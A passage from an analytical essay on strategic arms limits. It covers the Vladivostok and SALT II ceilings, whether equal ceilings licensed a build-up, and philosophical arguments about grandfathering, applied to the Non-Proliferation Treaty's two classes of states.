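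Muskie objected that there would have been no SALT I agreement if the United States had insisted on equal intercontinental forces, and that senators who believed in this condition should logically vote against the freeze. He was probably right about the agreement, since the Soviet side had refused equal levels throughout the talks. But his conclusion about the vote does not follow, because a senator can accept an unequal five-year freeze while seeking an equal treaty.

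### Why equal totals won in 1974

Gerald Ford's administration debated the two approaches again in the autumn of 1974, as he prepared to meet Brezhnev at Vladivostok. Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, leaned towards offsetting limits, which would let the Soviet Union keep more launchers and bombers in total and the United States have more missiles with MIRVs. James Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted equal totals.

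Kissinger's approach had a practical advantage. In 1972 the United States had no plans for more land-based missiles, so a higher limit on launchers would mostly have permitted weapons it did not intend to build. An allowance for more missiles with MIRVs would have protected an existing programme.

Several things favoured equal totals nonetheless. The Soviet Union had begun to deploy missiles with MIRVs in 1974, so offsetting limits would have required Moscow to accept a lower limit on a technology it was just acquiring. They would also have forced the administration to defend another Soviet lead in launchers, which Kissinger had advised against in March 1973. Finally, a treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could block it. Even if a third of the 56 senators who had voted for Jackson's amendment had changed their minds, the rest could have defeated a treaty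 with a lower American total.

Jackson also kept pressing the White House, writing to Nixon about the talks on 29 January 1974. In his reply, *Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry Jackson*, Nixon said he had told the American delegation to give particular attention to numerical levels, "taking account of throw weight", to phased reductions, and to limits on quality as well as quantity. Jackson had used almost the same phrase about throw-weight on the Senate floor. The similarity shows that Nixon thought it worth answering Jackson in Jackson's own terms, but a letter meant to placate a critic is weak evidence of what the negotiators would insist on.

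The amendment probably did not create the preference for equal totals. According to press reports that Van Cleave cited, the United States had already proposed equal levels in August 1970, two years before Jackson's amendment, and the unequal freeze departed from that position. The Joint Chiefs had their own military reasons for opposing a lower American total, and Kissinger's concern about how other countries would see the balance did not depend on Congress.

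The amendment's main effect was probably to make a second departure from equal totals politically difficult. Without it, Ford could have presented offsetting limits as a continuation of the policy that the Senate had approved by 88 to 2. Instead, his critics could quote a law against him, and he would have had to persuade dozens of senators to accept something they had voted to oppose. The amendment therefore seems to deserve much of the credit for ruling out unequal totals, but only a little for the idea of equal ones.

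Symington had predicted that Moscow would never accept a limit that left out American aircraft in Europe, but at Vladivostok Brezhnev agreed to an equal total that covered only missile launchers and heavy bombers. Jackson got the form of equality that the text of his amendment most clearly required, but not the equal throw-weight he had also spoken of.

The amendment did not specify where Ford should set the common number. On the 1972 figures, with bombers included, equal totals at 2,260 would have required the Soviet Union to give up about 240 launchers and bombers, but no American cuts. Equal totals at 2,500 would have required no Soviet cuts and allowed the United States to add 240. Both would have met Jackson's condition, but the higher number was much easier for Moscow to accept.

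## Ceilings set above existing forces at Vladivostok and in SALT II

Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal totals and set them at 2,400 delivery vehicles each, fewer than the Soviet Union had in 1974 but more than the United States had. Critics in Washington soon complained that the two leaders had given their armed services permission to build.

### The Vladivostok terms

Under the joint statement that the White House (1974) released on 24 November, the new agreement would run from October 1977, when the SALT I freeze was due to end, until the end of 1985. Talks on possible reductions after 1985 would begin by 1980 or 1981. The statement gave no figures for the ceilings, which Ford announced on 2 December. Each country could have 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs.

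The total included mobile missile launchers. A bomber normally counted as one, but each ballistic missile it carried with a range above 600 kilometres counted separately. The two leaders also kept the SALT I bans on building new silos and on converting light launchers into heavy ones.

Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Council Meeting*, described the bargaining to Ford's senior advisers. In October the Americans had proposed 2,200 delivery vehicles and 1,320 missiles with MIRVs for each side. The Soviet government accepted the MIRV figure but wanted 2,400 delivery vehicles for itself against 2,200 for the United States until 1985, and British submarine missiles counted in the American total. At Vladivostok Ford offered to accept a Soviet lead of 200 delivery vehicles until the end of 1983 in return for an American lead of 200 missiles with MIRVs. Brezhnev preferred a simple agreement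 with equal numbers, so the Americans got equal totals, but with the delivery vehicle ceiling at the Soviet figure of 2,400.

*SALT Two* (Sloss, 1978), written by a State Department official soon after the summit, compared the ceiling with each side's forces. The table uses its force figures and also shows the effect of the lower ceiling the Americans had first proposed.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Both |
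|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles, 1975 | 2,147 | 2,548 | 4,695 |
| Headroom at 2,400 | +253 | −148 | +105 |
| Headroom at 2,200 | +53 | −348 | −295 |

Under a ceiling of 2,400, the Soviet Union had to make a small cut and the United States could make a larger increase, so their combined total could rise slightly. The combined total would have fallen under a ceiling of 2,200.

The number of delivery vehicles the United States could have added depends on which bombers count. Sloss included 40 in storage and 142 older B-52s that he expected to be obsolete before 1986. Without those 182, the United States could have added 435 delivery vehicles. Officials had counted more stored bombers in 1973, and their total of 2,260 would have allowed only 140 more. Sloss's figure for Soviet forces also looks a little high, because he used the SALT I limits for missiles and his 190 bombers probably included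 tankers. The Soviet cut may therefore have been nearer 100 than 150.

The ceiling on MIRVs left far more room. If Ford was right that almost half of the 1,710 American missiles had MIRVs, the United States had roughly 800 such missiles and could add about 500. The Soviet Union was only starting to deploy them, so it could add nearly the full 1,320. Together the two countries could have 2,640, about three times as many as existed.

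### The charge that the ceilings licensed a build-up

This complaint predated Vladivostok. In 1972 the Senate took up the SALT I agreements just after a military procurement bill that continued the build-up of offensive weapons. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record, the speaker called this ironic and said that past arms agreements had too often accelerated the arms race.

Senator Jackson was the best-known critic of the Vladivostok agreement in December 1974. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear treaty support sought*, he thought the ceiling of 2,400 was too high and wanted Congress to send the agreement back for renegotiation. The agreement met the condition in his own amendment, and Schlesinger thought Jackson would suffer politically for attacking equal totals after demanding them for years.

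Sloss noticed that the agreement drew criticism from people who usually disagreed with each other. Supporters of arms control objected that it did little to curb weapons. People who distrusted arms control thought that such high limits would encourage competition, and that the Soviet Union would benefit because its missiles were larger. Others doubted that agreements had much effect on arms competition, and mainly disliked the administration's boasts.

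Part of the charge was that a ceiling becomes a target. The terms did not require the United States to have 2,400 delivery vehicles, but Ford talked as if they did. When a reporter asked whether he meant to stay below the ceiling or reach it, Ford first said he would stay below it, since that was the agreement. He then added, "we do have an obligation to stay up to that ceiling" (White House, *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States*, 1974). He had told his advisers the same that morning.

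The obligation came from the idea of equality. Kissinger told the same advisers that if Congress did not keep American forces up, it would be "buying perceived inferiority". Jackson's amendment had asked only for equal limits, but Ford and Kissinger were now asking for forces that matched the limits. A government that has praised an agreement for its equality will find it hard to explain why its own force stays below the equal ceiling. The 1972 freeze created no such pressure, because the United States was already at its limit. Sloss pointed out that the equal ceiling put pressure only on the United States, which would have to spend money to reach the common total, while the Soviet Union could reach it by retiring old weapons.

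Critics also expected the armed services to use the ceiling to argue for more money, and the minutes in Kissinger's file support this expectation. Schlesinger wanted about $95 billion for defence in the next budget, and the budget office wanted about $93 billion. Ford said he would discuss both the substance of the request and the perceptions that the agreement had created. Kissinger opposed any cut below Schlesinger's figure, arguing that the Soviet leaders might hold up the agreement if they concluded that the Americans had no chance of reaching their levels.

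The Press' *U.S. view of Vladivostok* (1974) reported that a few days later General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly favoured a build-up of strategic forces within the Vladivostok limits. "Build-up" was the newspaper's word. Brown was quoted as saying that the United States had to ensure "the adequacy of our strategic arsenal" within the agreed constraints while it worked towards reductions, and he did not elaborate. His remarks are weaker evidence than Ford's, but they came from the country's most senior officer and fit what the critics had predicted.

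Ford denied that strategic spending would rise. He expected it to stay at around $18 billion a year, plus inflation, until the two countries negotiated lower ceilings, and said it would have risen substantially without an agreement. Even if he was right, the ceiling helped protect the existing budget from cuts.

The critics' remaining complaint was about the quality of weapons. Firmage and Henry, two legal scholars, argued in *Vladivostok and Beyond* that the agreement put almost no restraint on improving them. They calculated that by 1985 the Soviet Union could replace 1,320 of its 1,410 silo-based missiles with larger ones carrying MIRVs, raising the number of warheads on its silo-based missiles from 1,410 to 6,700 or more. Doty (1975), in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, similarly found that the two sides could go ahead with most of the weapons they were planning, and would be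 constrained only after reaching the limits. But he credited the agreement with removing several old obstacles, such as Soviet claims to compensation for American aircraft in Europe.

The ceiling allowed more building than the headroom in the table, because each side could also replace old weapons with new ones. Sloss estimated that the United States might deploy as many as 665 new systems by 1986, by adding 250 to reach the ceiling and replacing 200 obsolete bombers and 214 old missiles. The Soviet Union might deploy more than 1,500 while its total fell.

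Ford treated the lack of a limit on throw-weight as an advantage. He told reporters that American commanders had chosen smaller, more accurate missiles years earlier, and that they could switch to larger ones if they wanted to and Congress paid for them. When asked whether that would be an arms race, he called it an attempt at equality in that area.

The two leaders had also declined to limit weapons that neither side was expected to build. In the Office of the Historian's record of the talks, Ford proposed that the Soviet Union put MIRVs on no more than 200 of its heavy missiles. In return, the United States would give up bomber-carried missiles with ranges above 3,000 kilometres. Ambassador Dobrynin told his own side that it would not want more than 200 anyway. Brezhnev agreed that this might be true but insisted on keeping the right to exceed 200, and neither limit was adopted. Kissinger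 offered to bet any amount that neither government would use the rights it had kept. He told advisers in Washington that generals everywhere refuse to give up the right to have more.

### The comparison with projected forces

The administration replied that critics were comparing the agreement with an ideal one, when the real alternative was no agreement. In his briefing, Kissinger gave two intelligence projections of what the Soviet Union would build without the agreement. The table compares these projections with the Vladivostok limits.

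| Soviet force without an agreement | Delivery vehicles | Above 2,400 | Missiles with MIRVs | Above 1,320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely programme | 2,600 | 200 | 1,950 | 630 |
| Maximum possible | 3,300 | 900 | 3,100 | 1,780 |

Ford told the public that the ceilings were "well below the force levels which would otherwise have been expected". This was fair for the MIRV limit, which was about a third below the most likely programme, but exaggerated for the limit on the total, which was only 8 percent below it.

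Ford had asked his advisers how much of this evidence he could safely release. William Colby, the CIA director, warned him that many of the projections were "judgmental and might be open to attack". Schlesinger suggested the more cautious claim that everyone agreed the Soviet programme could go beyond 2,400.

Sloss accepted that both countries could have built far more than 2,400, but had considerable doubt that either would have. The new Soviet land-based missiles seemed to be replacements for old ones, and he saw no military purpose for many more than the 950 submarine missiles that SALT I allowed. Past building rates are also a poor guide to what the Soviet Union would have built. Firmage and Henry extended the Soviet rates from just before the 1972 freeze, 250 land-based launchers and 128 submarine launchers a year, and got about 4,000 missile launchers after five years, well above the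 maximum in intelligence estimates for a longer period. The CIA had already concluded in 1972 that the big Soviet land-based programmes were over.

There is a better case that the ceiling restrained Soviet deployment of MIRVs. According to Sloss, the Soviet government had reportedly insisted earlier in 1974 on about 1,000 launchers with MIRVs by 1979. The ceiling of 1,320 allowed it to deploy about 120 a year until the end of 1985. At the peak of its earlier programmes it had deployed 250 to 300 missiles a year, all in new silos, whereas the new missiles would go into modified old ones. If the Soviet Union had wanted 1,000 by 1979 and continued deploying after that, it would probably have passed 1,320 before 1985.

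The agreement hardly restrained the United States, which planned to have between 1,286 and 1,320 missiles with MIRVs in 1986, including 240 on ten new Trident submarines. Kissinger acknowledged that a significantly lower limit would have jeopardised the Trident programme. In an August 1974 conversation reproduced on Wikisource, he told Ford that he had wanted a ceiling on strategic forces "beyond which we wouldn't go anyway", because the United States could not sustain an arms race. It is sensible for a government that expects to fall behind to negotiate a limit that holds back its rival without constraining its own plans. But the critics were right that the limit did not reduce any American programme.

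The administration also argued that without a limit, American planners might feel they had to prepare for the highest possible threat, 3,100 missiles with MIRVs, instead of 1,320 with one. A limit would let each side avoid building weapons to guard against a worst case that never came. A high ceiling has this benefit even if neither side would have exceeded it, so the argument did not depend on knowing what the Soviet Union would have done.

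The benefit was smaller than one might expect from the numbers. Sloss observed that the worst cases people feared most involved greater accuracy, better ways of hunting submarines and more warheads on each missile, none of which the agreement limited. A planner who knew that the Soviet Union could have only 1,320 missiles with MIRVs still had to guess whether each would carry three warheads or ten, for a total of about 4,000 or 13,200.

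Kissinger also told the advisers that it made no difference whether the ceiling was 2,400 or 2,200, since each side could destroy the other many times over at any level. Schlesinger asked him not to say so in public while they were trying to get the defence budget passed. Sloss similarly concluded that limits 25 percent lower would matter little strategically. This argument weakens both the critics' complaint about the height of the ceiling and the administration's claim to have achieved something important. If 200 delivery vehicles don't matter, holding the Soviet Union 200 below its likely programme doesn't matter either.

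### Carter's proposal and the SALT II limits

Kissinger had told Jackson's supporters that if they wanted lower ceilings, Congress should also vote up to $10 billion for new weapons, to give the Soviet government a reason to accept the lower limits. In March 1977, two months after Jimmy Carter took office, his administration proposed cuts to well below the Vladivostok numbers without such a programme, and the Soviet government rejected them. When SALT II came before the Senate in 1979, Carter's officials defended it by saying that Moscow had refused deeper reductions, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates*.

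The rejection fits Kissinger's warning, but it doesn't prove that 2,400 was the best Ford could have got. By 1977 the Soviet Union had been deploying missiles with MIRVs for more than two years, and Carter was reopening terms that Brezhnev had personally agreed. Deep cuts to an equal ceiling would also have required larger reductions from the Soviet Union. A common ceiling of 2,000 would have required it to scrap 504 delivery vehicles and the United States 283, based on the forces the two governments declared in 1979.

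SALT II lowered the Vladivostok ceiling. Its overall limit would start at 2,400 and fall to 2,250 from the beginning of 1981, with a year to finish the dismantling. The negotiators also added lower limits for particular types of weapons. The American Presidency Project's text of the treaty includes the forces each side declared on the day of signing, and subtracting these from the ceilings gives the room left under them.

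| What the limit covers | Limit | American force | American headroom | Soviet force | Soviet headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All delivery vehicles, at first | 2,400 | 2,283 | +117 | 2,504 | −104 |
| All delivery vehicles, from 1981 | 2,250 | 2,283 | −33 | 2,504 | −254 |
| Missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | +271 | 752 | +568 |
| Missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 | 1,046 | +154 | 752 | +448 |
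| Land-based missiles with MIRVs | 820 | 550 | +270 | 608 | +212 |

The final SALT II total of 2,250 delivery vehicles was below both sides' existing forces, so both had to cut. The charge that the ceiling allowed a build-up is therefore wrong for that total. The American cut was easy, though, because the treaty counted bombers in storage, and the United States could probably have met the limit by scrapping 33 that it no longer flew.

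The MIRV limits still left room for both sides, but they were tighter than at Vladivostok, where missiles could have filled the entire limit of 1,320. The American plan that Sloss had described, with at least 1,286 missiles, would have exceeded the new limit of 1,200. The Soviet force that worried Firmage and Henry, with 1,320 land-based MIRVed missiles, would have exceeded the limit of 820 by 500.

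The treaty also addressed part of the complaint about quality. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already tested on that type, and neither had tested more than ten on any type. Submarine missiles could carry no more than 14. Each side could introduce only one new type of land-based missile, and it had to be a light one. These rules allowed a great deal of modernisation, but they limited the number of warheads per missile, which the Vladivostok terms had left open.

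SALT II never came into force. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate on the treaty. Each government then said it would comply as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan ended the American commitment in May 1986, after accusing the Soviet Union of breaking its own.

### What the two sides built

The forces declared in 1979 help show what changed in the four and a half years after Vladivostok. The United States had 1,710 missile launchers, exactly as many as in 1972. Its total of 2,283 was higher than Sloss's 2,147, but Sloss had counted fewer bombers and the number of missiles was the same, so the difference probably does not reflect new construction. The Soviet Union had 2,348 missile launchers, compared with the roughly 2,358 that the 1972 freeze allowed. It had moved launchers from land to sea without increasing the number.

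Judging by these figures, the ceiling of 2,400 did not serve as a target for the United States, although Ford had spoken of an obligation to reach it. When Reagan dropped the limits in 1986, he said he did not expect the number of American strategic forces to grow appreciably, according to Atomic Archive.

The naval treaties show that a ceiling set above existing forces can have no visible effect for years and still shape a building programme once a government wants one. The American fleet had been below its treaty limits for years when, in 1934, Congress passed the Vinson–Trammell Act, which authorised construction up to those limits. The treaties did not cause this change of mind, which had more to do with Japan's expansion and the wish to create work during the Depression, but they did determine the size of the fleet that Congress authorised. Supporters of a larger navy did not have to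 argue about how large it should be, because Japan and Britain had already agreed to a figure.

Both sides, however, added MIRVed missiles quickly. The United States went from roughly 800 to 1,046, and the Soviet Union from almost none to 752. The Soviet figure was well short of the 1,000 that its negotiators had wanted by 1979, so the American projection for 1985 was probably too high, by an amount that depends on the assumed rate of Soviet deployment. The Soviet Union had added about 165 a year on average since deployment began. At that rate it would have reached the Vladivostok limit of 1,320 around the end of 1982 and had more than 1,800 by the end of 1985. But between November 1978 and June 1979 it added only 48, or fewer than 80 a year, and at that rate it would have had about 1,250 in 1985, still below the limit. The ceiling may also have influenced Soviet plans, so neither rate reliably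 shows what would have happened without it.

The critics were therefore right that a large build-up was legal and that it happened. The agreement did not start it, because the American and Soviet programmes both predated Vladivostok, and there is little sign that the limit sped up either one. The negotiators had set the limit high enough for the American plan to continue, which also left the Soviet Union free to build more than a thousand.

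An equal ceiling could have prevented this only at the Soviet level of 1974, which was close to zero. No American government of the time would have signed that, because the United States would have had to take the MIRVs off about 800 missiles already in service and lose the advantage it was relying on to make up for larger Soviet missiles.

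## Grandfathering and the claims of late entrants

Late entrants are states or firms that start or catch up after others have agreed limits. They often hold little or nothing, as the Soviet Union did with MIRVs in 1974. Any equal ceiling above zero lets them build, and a ceiling of zero makes the early holders give up everything. Negotiators who want neither result usually turn to grandfathering, which lets the early holders keep more than anyone else.

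The term "grandfathering" comes from American voting law. Potts, in *Trading Grandfathered Air*, notes that some writers date the first grandfather clauses to between 1890 and 1910. Southern states had begun to require voters to be literate or own property, and the clauses exempted men who could vote before a certain date, along with their descendants. Louisiana's clause of 1898 set the date at 1 January 1867, before most Black men in the South could vote.

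### What a holder can keep

A rule grandfathers a party if the party's earlier holding is itself a reason to allow it more. Unequal limits can also rest on other reasons, such as need. In 1972 the Soviet Union claimed that it needed extra submarines because of its geography. Its heavy missile launchers were grandfathered, since it was allowed to keep them because it had already built or begun them.

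The simplest grandfathering privilege lets owners keep what they already have. Under the American Clean Air Act, according to Potts, plants built before 1971 that have not been significantly modified need only meet the loosest emission standards. The privilege should end when a plant wears out, but it gives the owner a reason to keep the plant running. Some plants that seemed close to retirement in 1970 were still operating 45 years later.

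A larger allowance lasts longer than an exemption for existing weapons, because it also covers their replacements. The Washington Treaty's 5:5:3 ratio applied to new battleships as well as old ones, so if the treaty had stayed in force, Japan's lower limit would have remained even after every ship afloat in 1922 was replaced.

Early holders may also receive a larger vote. Their consent may be necessary to change the rules, which lets them protect their other privileges.

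Allowances can depend on past holdings to different degrees. Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, a study of rights to emit greenhouse gases, distinguishes a strong form, in which nothing except past emissions counts, from a weak one, in which they only break ties. In the moderate form that he defends, past emissions always count for something, but other considerations can outweigh them. For two states, with T as the total permitted and g as the weight on existing strength, a simple version is:

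A's limit = T × [g × A's share of existing forces + (1 − g) × ½]

Suppose again that A holds 100 units, B holds 60, and they agree on a total of 128. If g is 1, both take a proportional cut, to 80 and 48. If g is 0, both get 64. If g is one half, A gets 72 and B gets 56. Strong grandfathering and equal ceilings are therefore the two ends of one scale, and negotiators can choose a point between them.

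### The case for letting holders keep more

Luc Bovens, a philosopher, makes the best-known argument from past investment. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, starts from John Locke's account of how people come to own land. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People may take part of an unowned resource if they leave enough, and as good, for others and waste nothing.
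2. The early industrial countries used the atmosphere this way for a time. The first steam engine in England did little harm to anyone.
3. They invested on the basis of that use.
4. When a resource runs short, a fair rule gives some weight to investments that people made while their use was harmless.

So these countries may claim more than an equal share, at least at first. Bovens supports the last premise with the example of fishing. When fish stocks shrink, the European Union takes account of how much each member state's economy depends on fishing, rather than giving each the same catch per person.

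Bovens also thinks the argument breaks down in some cases. He finds little wrong with licensing the existing boats on a lake that becomes crowded around 1960 and making newcomers buy permits from their owners. But if governments had allotted emission rights by the same rule in 1960, they would have stopped poorer countries from industrialising, because those countries could not have afforded permits. Those countries would have stayed poor, whereas a person without a boat can find another hobby. He therefore wants unequal rights that steadily converge, with money from rich countries to help poorer ones.

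The second premise is hard to apply to weapons. A new missile usually makes a rival less secure as soon as it enters service, so an arsenal rarely has a harmless early period. Kamminga (2020), in *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics*, bases the claim on creating a resource rather than on using it first, arguing that fossil fuels became a resource only through the knowledge of the societies that developed them. That argument would fit an invention such as the atomic bomb better, but Kamminga adds a principle against doing harm, which a claim to keep nuclear weapons would have trouble meeting.

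A second argument concerns the hardship of cutting emissions. Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, imagines two equally rich agents, High, who emits 10 tonnes, and Low, who emits 5. They must reduce their total to 10 tonnes. With equal shares, High cuts 5 tonnes and Low cuts nothing. Knight prefers shares of 6 and 4, so that High cuts 4 and Low cuts 1, because High has built a way of life around emitting and would suffer more from the abrupt change. In the formula above, this split gives past emissions a weight of 0.6.

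The argument gives a rich leader only a weak claim against a poor late entrant. Knight supposes that a fair division of 10 tonnes might be 4 for High and 6 for a poor agent, but 3 for Low and 7 for the poor agent. High gets one extra tonne for its past emissions but still has the smaller share. Knight therefore expects grandfathering to matter mainly among rich countries. In 2009 Australia emitted 18.2 tonnes per person and Germany 9, and he suggests limits of 8 and 4. He describes the German cut as 44 percent, but it is 56 percent, the same as Australia's. For these two countries, his moderate rule is practically a proportional cut.

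When a state dismantles weapons, it loses security against its rivals, though much less if they cut too. It also saves money. Scrapping a battleship, for example, ends spending on its crew and upkeep. Some countries have relied on another state's weapons, such as Japan and West Germany, which gave up the option of nuclear weapons partly because they had American protection. But this gives them a claim to protection, which need not require an American arsenal of any particular size.

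The remaining argument for grandfathering is that the strong must consent. It assumes that an agreement without them would achieve little, that they will not sign unless they keep more than the weak, and that an unequal agreement is better for the weak than none. If all three premises hold, the weak have good reason to accept, but that does not make the terms fair. Bovens compares such concessions to negotiating with the Mafia, and Knight compares them to paying protection money.

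This argument also justifies only the smallest privilege that will persuade stronger parties to sign, and they have good reason to exaggerate what they need. The Soviet government refused equal levels throughout SALT I, then accepted equal totals two and a half years later.

### The case against

Simon Caney, the most prominent critic of grandfathered emissions, made two objections in 2009, which Kamminga quotes at length. He argued that grandfathering ignores need and would "lock members of developing countries into a permanent state of poverty", and that it rewards people for causing environmental damage when they should bear the cost of it.

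The first objection has less force against limits on weapons, because no country needs warheads to escape poverty. It regains that force if the rule also restricts civilian technology. The second objection has more force against limits on weapons, because governments built weapons to be able to do harm, while emitters did harm as a by-product of heating homes and running factories.

Knight objects that holding something first gives no right to it. He thinks it absurd that emitting carbon should by itself earn anyone a right to emit more. The early users in Bovens's argument had a chance to take a share, but people born later have nothing left to take, so a rule that respects the first claims treats the two groups unequally. Bovens partly accepts this. An owner who worked hard to keep the only working well going may deserve some reward, but the heirs' claim weakens with each generation.

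Another weakness of grandfathering is that it depends on the choice of date. As Knight points out, a rule based on last year's emissions fully counts what happened 364 days ago and ignores what happened the day before that year began. A country might get too small an allowance because the base year was unusually warm, and France made much the same complaint about its navy in 1921.

The philosopher Axel Gosseries would deny compensation to people who should have seen that their privileges were illegitimate. In Knight's summary, Gosseries says that men can't demand payment from women when an employer stops discriminating in favour of men. Knight replies that ordinary citizens did not choose their country's emissions, and that the harm from driving a car is much harder to see than the harm from owning slaves. This reply is less helpful to states with nuclear weapons, because their governments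 chose to build them and knew what the weapons could do.

None of this proves that equal limits are fair, because need can justify unequal limits even when past holdings cannot. *Just Emissions* (Caney 2012) also rejects equal emission rights per person, since people in cold places need more fuel and some people need more electricity for medical equipment. The United States likewise argued in 1936 that equal navies would give unequal security.

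### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. China had first tested only 26 months before the cutoff.

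| | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | May keep them, with no limit on number | May not make or acquire them |
| Inspection of civilian nuclear material | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Peaceful nuclear technology (Article IV) | Right to use it, duty to share | Right to use it, duty to share |
| Disarmament (Article VI) | Duty to negotiate in good faith | Duty to negotiate in good faith |
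| Amendments | Each can block one | Can block one only while on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency |

The treaty gives the five all three privileges: they keep their weapons, they may replace or add to them without limit, and they have a permanent veto over amendments. In terms of ceilings, the treaty sets a limit of zero for most parties and no limit for the five.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon status was already 18 months past when the treaty opened for signature, so no state could qualify by hurrying its first test. At the Washington naval conference, by contrast, credit for unfinished ships had rewarded navies for work already done.

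An equal rule would have been difficult to write into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Any equal ceiling above zero would let states without nuclear weapons build them, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states would not accept zero. Even a ceiling of 100 warheads for each of the treaty's 191 parties would permit 19,100, far more than the roughly 12,000 that exist. The best defence of the treaty's two classes of state is therefore that each new nuclear-armed state increases the danger to every state, including those excluded. This is a reason to stop the spread at some point, whether or not the five deserved their weapons.

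India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its diplomats had argued throughout the negotiations that the treaty would stop weapons spreading to new states while letting existing arsenals grow. They also objected that only the states without weapons would have to accept inspections and give up peaceful nuclear explosions. India had security concerns as well. It had lost a border war in 1962 to China, now one of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognized, and had no guarantee of protection that it trusted.

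The fairness argument and the security argument lead to different outcomes, much as the Japanese navy's demands for safety and for equal rank did. Universal disarmament would have ended the inequality, and Rajiv Gandhi proposed in 1988 that all states eliminate their nuclear weapons by 2010. The security argument, which concerned China, instead supported an Indian deterrent. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. Had negotiators chosen a cutoff eight years later, India would have been the sixth nuclear-weapon state.

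Gosseries's test also counts against the five. In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons. The other four built theirs after governments had publicly called for eliminating such weapons, although the commission's talks soon failed and nobody had banned them.

### What the other parties got in return

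The states without nuclear weapons received two main promises. In Article IV the parties recognised a right to peaceful nuclear technology and agreed to help one another develop it. In Article VI they agreed to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. Neither article sets a numerical target or a deadline.

The first return, access to civilian nuclear technology, has been uneven. India's 1974 device used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which tightened controls on sales to everyone. In 2008 the group exempted India, allowing its members to sell India civilian nuclear technology even though it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons. India made some promises in exchange, including inspections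 at its civilian plants. Still, it obtained much of what Article IV offers without accepting the limit of zero weapons that the treaty's non-nuclear parties had accepted.

Iran shows how hard it is to separate the civilian right from the military ban. It is a party to the treaty and claims the right to enrich uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, at higher enrichment, a bomb. In June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found it in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel, which has never joined the treaty, attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them nine days later.

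The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from close to 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986 before falling to about 12,000 by 2025. Most of that fall followed the end of the Cold War and came through agreements between Washington and Moscow, so Article VI probably contributed little. The last of those agreements, New START, expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. China's stock, meanwhile, roughly doubled from about 300 in 2020 to about 600 in 2025.

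The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better at stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026: the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty. American protection of allies is part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons, and nobody can know what would have happened without the treaty. But most non-nuclear parties have probably gained from their neighbours' restraint, even though the five have largely failed to deliver the disarmament they promised.

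### Four remedies

Compensation gives late entrants something other than the weapon. It is more dependable when both sides deliver at once, as with the limits on Pacific bases in Article XIX of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, than when one side promises to pay later. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that they reached that amount in 2022, two years late. Compensation also leaves the late entrant's lower rank unchanged, and rank was much of the Japanese navy's grievance.

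An expiry date on the privilege suits the argument from past investment, because holders need only enough time to adjust. Kamminga describes a version by Rudolf Schuessler, who treats the discovery of global warming as bad luck for economies already dependent on fossil fuel. Schuessler would let them reduce emissions gradually, with a claim that shrinks over time.

An expiry date also gives late entrants leverage if they can credibly threaten to leave. SALT I ran for only five years, and the NPT originally had a term of 25, after which its parties had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and in return the non-nuclear parties got stronger reviews, a commitment to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force, and no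 such zone exists. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. After giving up the expiry date, the non-nuclear parties had little leverage left except the threat to withdraw.

Under convergence, the parties start from unequal limits and move to equal ones on a schedule. Knight describes a climate proposal of this kind, Contraction and Convergence, in which the total also falls. In the earlier formula, g goes from 1 to 0. Here is how that would work for states A and B if they cut their total from 160 to 100 in four equal steps:

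| Step | Weight on existing strength (g) | Total | Limit for A | Limit for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 160 | 100 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 145 | 86 | 59 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 130 | 73 | 57 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 115 | 61 | 54 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

B is never allowed to build more, and it accepts small cuts in return for eventual equality. The total has to fall for this to work, since equal limits at the original total would let B build more. A makes most of the cuts and could refuse to continue at any step, so B has to trust A for years.

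Late entrants also care about how long convergence takes. Before the Copenhagen conference, Denmark and other rich countries drafted a text that leaked to the Guardian. According to Bovens, developing countries calculated that under this draft, rich countries would still emit about twice as much per person as developing countries in 2050. Developing countries were outraged because they expected equality much sooner.

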